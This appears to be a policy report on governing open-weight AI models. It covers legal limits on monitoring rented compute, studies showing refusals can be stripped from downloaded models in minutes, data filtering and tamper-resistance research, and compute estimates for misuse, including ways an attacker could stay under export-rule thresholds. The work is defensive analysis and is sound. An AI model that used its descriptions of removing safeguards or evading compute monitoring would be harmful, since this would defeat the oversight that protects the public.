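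The government doesn't need a warrant if the customer voluntarily consents to a search, so a provider might include that consent in its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether this works. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court found that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive agreed to a scan of his folders when he accepted terms that let Microsoft look for violations. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that people could expect privacy in their emails even though the internet provider's terms gave it a right to access them.

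In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), another court held that a passing mention of law enforcement in a provider's terms was not enough to establish users' consent, but a plain statement that the provider would actively help the police was enough. Lu finds no such statement in the three big cloud providers' terms, which describe customers as responsible for their own data.

Providers could rewrite their terms so that customers agree to monitoring. A business whose lawyers negotiate its cloud contract would find it harder to claim it had misunderstood the terms than someone who scrolls past those of an email service. But if a law required every provider to include the same clause, customers could refuse it only by leaving the cloud, and it would be hard to call their consent voluntary.

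### Reports and decryption tools as compelled speech

Lu's other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report a customer's name, payment details and use of compute would pass this test.

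The 2024 proposal also called for cloud providers to report training runs of models that could help with cyberattacks. To identify these models, a provider might have to judge what an unfinished model could do and what its developer intended. Lu argues that this judgement is not purely factual, so courts might examine the requirement more strictly.

If customers encrypt their data, the provider cannot inspect it without a tool to bypass the encryption. Lu argues that forcing the provider to write such a tool would probably be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption software in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Companies that advertise strong privacy would have to write code that contradicts their message. The government would then need to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu expects the government to fail, because the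 tool would expose many innocent customers' data, and offenders could still add their own encryption.

The argument about speech is weaker than the one about searches. The court that decided the best-known case on code as speech, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), later withdrew its opinion. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to get into a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved the question. Some scholars also argue that code which only makes a machine do something is not speech. *Junger* concerned a restriction on a professor who wanted to publish code, whereas a cloud provider's decryption tool would probably stay secret. Even if the provider lost its argument about speech, a customer could still challenge forced decryption as a government search.

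Lu therefore accepts rules that require providers to report objective facts they already have, such as who paid, how much compute they used and how long a training run lasted. She objects to rules that make providers judge what a model is for or disclose the customer's content. Lu concedes that this limit makes monitoring less useful, because the facts that are easiest to collect may reveal little about danger. She hopes that chips might one day report only how much compute a customer used and where.

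### Practical objections to identity checks

Lu accepts identity checks, but cloud companies and their allies oppose them for practical reasons. ITIF argues that the people the government most wants to find will use stolen cards, shell companies or verified accounts bought on criminal markets. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

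ITIF also doubts that providers could check only foreigners, as the 2024 proposal required. A foreigner could claim to be American unless Americans also had to prove who they were. Providers would have to examine identity documents in many languages, which would delay new customers. Stored scans of those documents would attract hackers. ITIF expects some law-abiding foreign customers to choose a provider outside the United States.

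The comparison with banks also has limits. Banks can see the transactions they report, and the law protects them from liability for reporting, but ITIF says cloud companies generally cannot see their customers' content and lack equivalent protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but warned that the proposal's reporting duty would force some providers to violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law.

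The industry made many of these arguments before Commerce published the proposal. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* describes a report to the president by an advisory committee of technology and telecommunications companies. Amazon's chief security officer co-wrote the report, which said that identity checks would probably do "more harm than good" and could help Chinese cloud providers. Members approved its recommendations unanimously. The committee included a representative of Microsoft, although Microsoft had proposed know-your-customer checks for powerful AI that year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) later added that the checks would especially burden small businesses.

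Cloud providers would have to pay for the checks, which experts told The Record could cost billions of dollars. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration cybersecurity official, said banks also spent billions on their checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought the security benefits might justify a similar expense for cloud providers, but wanted to know whether cheaper methods would work as well. A senior Biden administration official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. The objection that customers can use false papers is strongest for state hackers. Less skilled offenders may not have a convincing false identity, and buying one costs money and increases their risk of getting caught.

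The critics offered alternatives. The industry group i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would be cheap, but a criminal could lie. The 2024 proposal itself offered a more promising option: providers might avoid the identity checks if they ran a programme to deter abuse of their services. The Institute for Security and Technology was studying how several providers might run one together. ITIF wanted the government and companies to exchange information about attacks continuously, so that each could see more than its own part of an operation.

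### European limits

European law places a more explicit limit on mandatory monitoring. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, forbids any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The Act's preamble lists cloud computing among the services it covers.

The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the ban on general monitoring in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music rights society sought an order requiring the social network Netlog to filter all its users' files for copyrighted works, and the Court held that EU law did not allow it. A duty to search every cloud customer's machine for AI misuse would probably fail for the same reason.

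The ban allows some targeted measures. In a 2019 case involving Facebook, the Court allowed national judges to order a company to find and remove copies of a specific illegal post. Providers can also look for illegal content voluntarily without automatically losing their protection from liability. A duty to verify customers' identities or report their total use of compute would probably be lawful under Article 8, because the provider would not have to examine what customers store. The EU could create an exception in a later law, though that law would still have to respect fundamental rights.

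Data protection law is another obstacle, especially to American demands for monitoring. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cloud provider that handles personal data for a customer may generally use it only on the customer's instructions, unless the law of the EU or a member state requires otherwise, so an American monitoring rule would not be enough. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, so an American provider could face conflicting duties if the US government told it to report what it found in a French hospital's files. The conflict could extend to identity checks, because names, email addresses and IP addresses can be personal data. A model or dataset with no personal information would fall outside the GDPR.

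European governments may object to a check even where the law permits it. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) cites a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which could share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had reported.

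### Whether a narrow check would catch misuse

Supporters of compute monitoring can answer many of these objections by keeping the checks narrow. Egan and Heim would apply them only to the largest customers and measure compute from billing records, without inspecting anyone's data. Allison and Triolo note that American officials could defend the 2024 proposal's training reports on similar grounds, because the reports would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. Narrow checks would probably satisfy Lu and would spare small businesses most of the cost.

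A rule that applies only above a compute threshold would miss most misuse of downloaded models, because an offender who rents only a few chips stays far below it. Under Lu's analysis, the government could probably require providers to identify every customer, however small. But the industry's objections about cost would then apply in full, and providers could verify a customer's name without learning what the customer was doing.

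In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider a compromise in which software could look for narrow signs of serious misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens. If it found one and the customer's use of compute also rose sharply, the provider might inspect selected records, unless the activity fitted the legitimate work of a verified customer. The researchers doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, and they are unsure whether misuse would require enough compute to stand out.

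This compromise suits managed model services best, because their providers have their own reasons to stop abuse and could run such a system without a government order. In raw compute rental, the system would need access to data that the large providers have promised not to look at, and a law requiring that access would raise all of Lu's objections. Someone who downloads a model to escape its developer's safeguards has the same reason to choose raw rental.

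## Whether safeguards can survive after download

The need to monitor rented computers depends partly on how long a model's safeguards last after its weights are published. If a downloaded model kept refusing dangerous requests no matter how its user modified it, publishing weights would be much less dangerous, and governments would have less reason to ask cloud providers for help.

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, published a test of current safeguards. They used a free program from the code-sharing site GitHub that automatically removes a model's refusals. According to the law firm Akerman, the program can strip safety protections from open-weight models in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the test covered Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3.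 Once modified, the models responded to prompts about creating a biological weapon and building malware to steal credit card data, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

As with CivAI's question about poliovirus, the answers show that the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked. How dangerous a model is without refusals depends on what it learned in training.

### Why refusals come off so easily

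A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer uses far fewer examples to teach it how to behave, including which requests to refuse. Refusal training affects whether the model will discuss a subject, but its knowledge of the subject stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has.

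Someone can therefore remove the refusals by undoing a small change, without teaching the model any chemistry or programming, and the model loses little of its ability. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near 0%, while the model kept its ability to answer difficult science questions.

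Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that trains a model to write notes in its own style could do this without noticing. Tse and colleagues work at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

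### How far altered models have spread

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies of these models, many small enough to run on a home computer. Until November 2025, removing safeguards required some understanding of a model's internals, and about 89 of these models appeared each month, not counting compressed copies. Then a program that automated the work came out, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

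These figures are approximate. 10a Labs searched for keywords and used a language model to sort the results, so it could have missed models that their makers did not advertise as uncensored. According to Akerman, the program's creator reports a much higher total for this tool alone, with more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads. Curry instead describes 3,500 as the number of models the program works on. The monthly counts from 10a Labs imply that people had used the program to make fewer than 1,000 models by early March, not counting compressed copies, so the creator's figure may include those copies or models made later.

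Altered models are hard to remove because if Hugging Face deletes an original, other accounts and sites still offer copies in several formats. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so platforms could slow the spread by acting against a few large distributors. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but anyone can compress the remaining originals again.

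10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

Most of this activity involves small models. About 41% of the altered models have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. Tse and colleagues note that altering or running the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, which limits who can do it. But one skilled team can do the work and publish the result for everyone else. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August a Palo Alto start-up launched a version without many of the usual safeguards.

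Some models don't need altering. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model refused nothing.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, a developer can try to prevent it from learning that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea for biology.

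The filter started with a list of terms common in texts about dangerous biology. Software searched every training document for these terms and cleared about 92% of the documents. In the milder version, a small AI classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest version removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

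The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion pieces of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text for comparison. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on these questions but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

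Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million pieces of text. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. In the researchers' own comparison, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards.

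This is a large improvement over a weak standard. The longest attack took about 10¹⁹ calculations, assuming the usual six per weight for each piece of text. One leading AI chip could do that in about nine hours, for roughly $100 at Amazon's list price. Collecting 300 million pieces of relevant text may be harder than paying for the chip, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether that would be much of an obstacle.

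O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use relevant passages in the prompt to answer the questions. Many AI systems now search the web, so a user could supply the missing knowledge without training the model. A second defence, applied after training, helped against this, but none of the researchers' defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

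Filtering could still help if the attacker doesn't know which documents to look for. Human experts search their own field more effectively than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model, both with web access, on long and realistic tasks.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible, since gpt-oss was still trained on about half of that material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught. OpenAI also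 offers a more hopeful interpretation, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology data.

It is also uncertain whether filtering would work as well on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, which O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make competitive. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from a few documents that slip through the filter. They might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

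Filtering training data appears to work when a developer removes most of a scientific field, but much less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, or for very narrow topics. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a model must be able to recognise a security flaw to fix it. Moonshot said it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet the model matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on the UK institute's simulated networks. Without a version trained on the full data for comparison, researchers can't tell how much the removal helped.

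Anthropic published a possible alternative in July 2026. Its researchers and their co-authors trained models to keep selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the public file. Approved users might then get the complete model. Tse and colleagues caution that this has worked only at small scale.

Outsiders also have to trust a developer's account of how it filtered its training data. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had excluded certain material without revealing the rest of the data. But Casper and colleagues say this still takes far too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of training examples.

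### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers who have already trained a model, or who don't want to remove useful science from its training data, can try to make its safeguards harder to undo. One method repeatedly simulates an attacker's attempt to restore the harmful behaviour during training, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt works less well. A second method, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. "Unlearning" methods try to erase specific knowledge.

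Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues compared these reports with tests by other researchers and found that the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps and many failed within dozens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly reported in August 2025 that a few dozen examples and minutes of training were enough to defeat such safeguards.

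The two sets of results differ because a safeguard's developers usually train the model against one kind of attack and test it against something similar. Fine-tuning on different data, or even at a different learning rate, can defeat a safeguard that had looked strong. People who download the model may also prune it, compress it or merge it with another, and each change can affect the safeguards. Casper and colleagues say no standard test yet covers the full range of these attacks and changes.

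Unlearning often has the same weakness as refusal training, because it hides knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored supposedly erased knowledge. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about dangerous subjects, so that it would mislead anyone who got past its refusals. They had trouble making this work at scale and reported it as a negative result.

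Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is too early to dismiss this research, and they want more investment in it. Tse and colleagues also see it as worth pursuing, but they report that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user can make, which agrees with the earlier findings.

No method is likely to make tampering impossible, since someone with enough data and compute can always retrain the model. The realistic aim is to make removing a safeguard expensive, ideally almost as expensive as training a new model, which few criminals could afford. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

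### Testing the worst version someone could make

A developer who cannot make safeguards last can still test how a model behaves without them. The usual safety test counts how often a model refuses, so it doesn't measure this. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most detailed public example of a test that does.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars for compute, but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser better.

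The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, the model outscored human experts on the same questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was also weaker at hacking. In outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not greatly advance it.

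The study has some weaknesses. OpenAI gave the hostile training only to its own model, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with rival open models. OpenAI also chose the danger level and made the final decision itself. The results describe only what an attacker could do in August 2025. People can still download gpt-oss and combine it with newer search tools, better training methods and new data, so they may be able to make a more dangerous version than was possible at release.

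Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. OpenAI had expected this and had based its case for publishing on the limits of the model's abilities, so that case did not depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests.

Few developers have followed this example. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI reported such a test. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in a sentence or two, and none mentioned training against tampering. Developers may have taken steps they didn't document.

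Tse and colleagues treat this kind of test as necessary in their framework, regardless of who requires or runs it. They would allow full publication only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after someone had removed the safeguards or trained the model for harm. They also cite evidence that the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with the model's size. Testing a small version could therefore make a larger one seem safer than it is.

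### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to discover problems while it can still act on them. The developer might first give access to a few testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and only later publish the weights. At each stage before publication, it can watch how people use the model, strengthen the safeguards or decide to go no further.

When Casper and colleagues checked those ten model families in October 2025, none of the developers reported using this method for safety. Z.ai reported doing so in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave Z.ai time to work on the model's safeguards but could not protect them after publication, as the Palo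 Alto start-up's version soon showed.

A trial period is more useful if testers can change the model as well as talk to it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let outsiders fine-tune the model on its own machines and deliberately allow harmful training data. The developer would then see realistic attempts at misuse before releasing the weights. A company that never plans to release its model would normally block that data.

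The developer could also give users part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. This would preserve some control, but each answer would take longer because the two parts must keep exchanging data. If the withheld part is small, an attacker may be able to reconstruct it. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

Encryption could in theory let people hold a complete model that works only with the developer's permission. Current methods for running encrypted models can handle tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Developers could also tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users lack this specialised hardware. A model restricted in either way would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not run it independently.

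### Tracing altered copies

Watermarks and fingerprints don't stop misuse, but they might show where a text or a model came from. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In the simplest kind, the program that runs the model adds the pattern, so a user can turn it off. Developers can instead train the pattern into the weights, but tests in 2025 showed that such watermarks can become undetectable after common changes, including fine-tuning, compression and merging with another model.

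A fingerprint identifies the model itself. A developer might train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to its weights. Some fingerprints survive considerable changes to the model, but they remain vulnerable to distillation, which copies a model's answers rather than its weights.

Investigators can also compare two models' weights for signs of shared origin, even if neither model contains a planted mark. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a modified model still resembles its parent. This could help a site such as Hugging Face find altered copies of a banned model, which exact file matching would miss. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping the whole site would take millions of comparisons, and models that mix several parents are harder to trace.

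Many uploaders don't try to hide a model's origin. 10a Labs could tell where the original developer was based from the public descriptions of about 96% of the altered models it examined. Tracing methods would matter mainly when uploaders do hide the origin. They would help little with a model that never leaves a criminal's computer, although a surviving text watermark might still link a fraudulent email to the model that generated it.

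### What would settle the question

Nearly all the evidence indicates that refusals can be removed after download, so another ten-minute demonstration would add little. It is still unclear whether a developer can permanently keep a dangerous ability out of a capable model. The most convincing evidence that this is possible would be a public model whose safeguards withstood well-funded attempts to remove them over a stated period.

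For the result to be convincing, the model would have to be close to the best available at the time, and independent teams would need budgets like the one OpenAI assumed. A million dollars is about 10,000 times the estimated cost of the longest attack on the filtered biology models. The teams should be allowed to combine fine-tuning with web search, since that combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. They would succeed if the altered model gave more dangerous help than people could already get elsewhere, even if it still refused some requests.

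A year would be a reasonable minimum, because attackers' methods improve after a model is released. The developer would also have to show that the model had kept its useful abilities, or competitors would have little reason to copy the method.

O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, data and code, so other researchers can already try parts of this test at small scale. If a large filtered model failed, that would be evidence against the filter it used, but a better filter might still work. A pass would apply only to the subject tested. Success in biology, for example, would not show that a model could be made safe against misuse for hacking, where dangerous knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge.

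## How much computing power misuse requires

Checks on rented computers can catch misuse only if offenders have to rent enough computing power to be noticed. Running the largest open-weight models privately requires renting chips or spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy them, but even these rentals are small by the standards of current rules. Many smaller models run on a home computer.

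### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs nearly all of that data in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's H100, which many cloud providers rent out, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so 20 chips could just hold the weights. Providers usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so three servers would probably be enough.

In practice, running Kimi K3 on 80-gigabyte chips takes four servers of eight chips each. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, explains why. The software cuts each layer of the model into equal slices and gives one to each chip. Kimi K3's layers have 96 parallel units called attention heads and pass on lists of 7,168 numbers, so the number of chips must divide both 96 and 7,168. Twenty-four does not divide 7,168. Sixteen divides both,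 but each chip would then have to hold about 98 gigabytes. Thirty-two is the only number that meets both the division and memory requirements.

Hyperstack ran the model this way the day after Moonshot published it. Setting up the four servers took about 52 minutes and cost $55, mostly for the time spent downloading the weights. The model produced about six tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second for a single user, roughly as fast as a person reads.

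The model needs fewer chips if each has more memory. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that it ran on two servers with 16 Nvidia H200 chips in total. One server with eight of the newer B300 chips is enough. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, but Hyperstack explains that this is for efficiency.

These numbers are far below the November 2026 export rule's limit of 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). Thirty-two H100s total about 506,000 TPP, or 4% of the limit. Hyperstack used a slower version of the chip, so its servers had an even lower total. A customer would need about 760 H100s to reach the limit, enough to run 23 copies of Kimi K3. Even then, the rule would not apply to most customers outside China and the other restricted countries.

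*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per chip-hour and cites a market median near $3.39. At that median, 32 chips cost about $108 an hour. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 chips, on machines it could take back at short notice. Amazon's reserved blocks cost $5.97 per chip-hour, or $191 an hour for 32 chips, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

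Buying the chips avoids the cloud provider but costs far more than renting. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so 32 would cost about $800,000, not counting the servers. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about 17 million yuan, or $2.4 million, and draw 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply. A government or a rich criminal group could afford this, but most offenders who wanted their own copy of the model would have to rent.

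Renting machines to run the model can also cost more than paying a host for answers. Moonshot's service charges $15 per million tokens of output. The 16 H200s produced about 147 tokens a second when handling 54 requests at once, or about 530,000 an hour. Moonshot would charge about $8 for that much text, while renting the 16 chips for an hour would cost $32 even at $2 per chip. A large, well-run operation on newer chips would narrow the difference. Still, an offender who doesn't expect to be noticed has a financial reason to use a managed service, whose operator can filter requests, rather than pay extra for the privacy of raw compute.

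### Models that fit on one graphics card

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone, which brings the total to about 18 gigabytes. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can therefore run the model on short texts, though long documents need more memory. The card's owner can download the model once, disconnect from the internet and use it for years without involving a cloud provider.

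Someone with such a card can therefore misuse a model without appearing in any provider's records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to oversee models while people are using them, and describes consumer hardware as a gap in the coverage of measures that depend on commercial providers.

Developers influence how soon a model reaches home computers. When DeepSeek published R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, and an ordinary desktop computer could run some of them. Moonshot AI released no small versions of Kimi K3. Just holding Kimi K3's full weights would take 25 desktop computers with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the connections between them would be too slow for normal use. But other people can train small models on Kimi K3's answers, and its licence lets them share the results.

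### Training, fine-tuning and inference compared

Most compute rules use thresholds suited to training. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how many chips it used to train Kimi K3, but a smaller model gives an idea of the scale. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model developed for a South Korean government project. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median price of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips. At that price, the planned training would cost about $4.7 million.

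Fine-tuning can take many chips too, but mainly for their memory, because the software has to store extra numbers for each weight while it adjusts the model. Solaiman and colleagues report that changing all 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same rate, Kimi K3 would need about 22 terabytes, the combined memory of 280 H100s.

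In their longest attempt to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on the same amount would take about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations. At 40% of full speed, 280 H100s could do this in about half an hour, for less than $1,000 at the median price. Training a small add-on instead of changing every weight would take fewer chips.

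The table compares these jobs with the limit in the November rule. The shares measure how much chip power each job needs at one time, regardless of who the customer is.

| Job | Approximate hardware | Share of the 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training A.X K2 | 512 B200s for 70 days | 150% |
| Changing all of Kimi K3's weights | 280 H100s for under an hour at good speed | 37% |
| Running Kimi K3 | 32 H100s for as long as needed | 4% |
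| O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack on a small model | One H100 for nine hours | 0.1% |
| Running a 30-billion-parameter model | One gaming card at home | No rental |

A limit based on processing speed works poorly for inference. Kimi K3 needs the memory of 32 H100s, but when Hyperstack's servers answered one user at a time, they used less than a ten-thousandth of the chips' rated speed. Someone using Kimi K3 to plan an attack may therefore need many chips but perform very few calculations.

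Ansari points out that the main training thresholds, including those in the EU's AI Act and the revoked Executive Order 14110, don't cover inference. The November rule, which came out two months after Ansari's paper, does cover it, because the rule's limit applies to chips whether the customer uses them to train a model or to run one.

### Which harms grow with more inference

Extra inference helps an offender most when a computer can check the result. For example, an exploit either works or fails, so an attacker can have a model try hundreds of approaches and keep one that works. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into the UK AI Security Institute's small simulated network in three of ten attempts. At that rate, five attempts would have an 83% chance of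 at least one success, and ten would have a 97% chance.

In a real company, failed attempts might alert the security staff, who could block later ones. An attacker looking for flaws in a program can avoid this by searching their own copy in private. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, enough at the median price to rent a server with eight H100s for about 37 hours.

More inference can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a four-billion-parameter Qwen model matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by generating many answers and repeatedly combining them. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They caution that this works only within limits.

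An attacker might avoid compute monitoring by replacing a large model on 32 rented chips with a small one that runs for weeks on a single card at home. No cloud provider would see this computation, even though the total could be greater.

Running many agents at once is harder at home. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. However, nobody was defending it, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Both models are closed, so an outsider would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use them this way.

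If an open model reached that ability at a similar cost, an attacker with $100,000 could make about 600 attempts. Spread over many companies, those attempts could do far more damage than a single expert. The attacker still wouldn't need to rent an unusual amount of computing power. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a customer could run 47 copies of Kimi K3 on H200s and stay below the November limit. If each copy handled 54 requests at a time, about 2,500 agents could work at once. Even at the H100's median price, the chips would cost about $2,500 an hour, a large bill that a new customer might have to explain.

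The compute needed for fraud also grows with volume, but each message takes little. A million personalised emails of 300 words come to about 400 million tokens. If a small model on a gaming card produced 1,000 tokens a second by working on many emails at once, it would finish in less than five days. More compute than that would not help fraudsters much, because they also need to get past spam filters and find bank accounts to receive the money. Live voice or video calls with thousands of victims would take more compute, because the model would have to answer everyone without delay.

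Biological misuse could kill the most people, but it might need the least compute and so leave the smallest trace in a provider's billing records. Someone seeking instructions for making a virus needs correct answers, and a thousand long answers come to only about two million tokens, which the 16 H200s could generate in about four hours. Producing more answers would help less than in hacking, because the offender cannot test them on a computer and would need laboratory work to find out which are right.

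### How quickly the answer changes

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. If the cost of the UK institute's simulated attack fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $168 to about $13 after one year and $1 after two.

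Costs are falling mainly because better models and software do more with each hour of chip time, not because chips are cheaper to rent. H100 rental prices had risen 40% by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Sarı's median rental price for chips of the H100's generation also rose, from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

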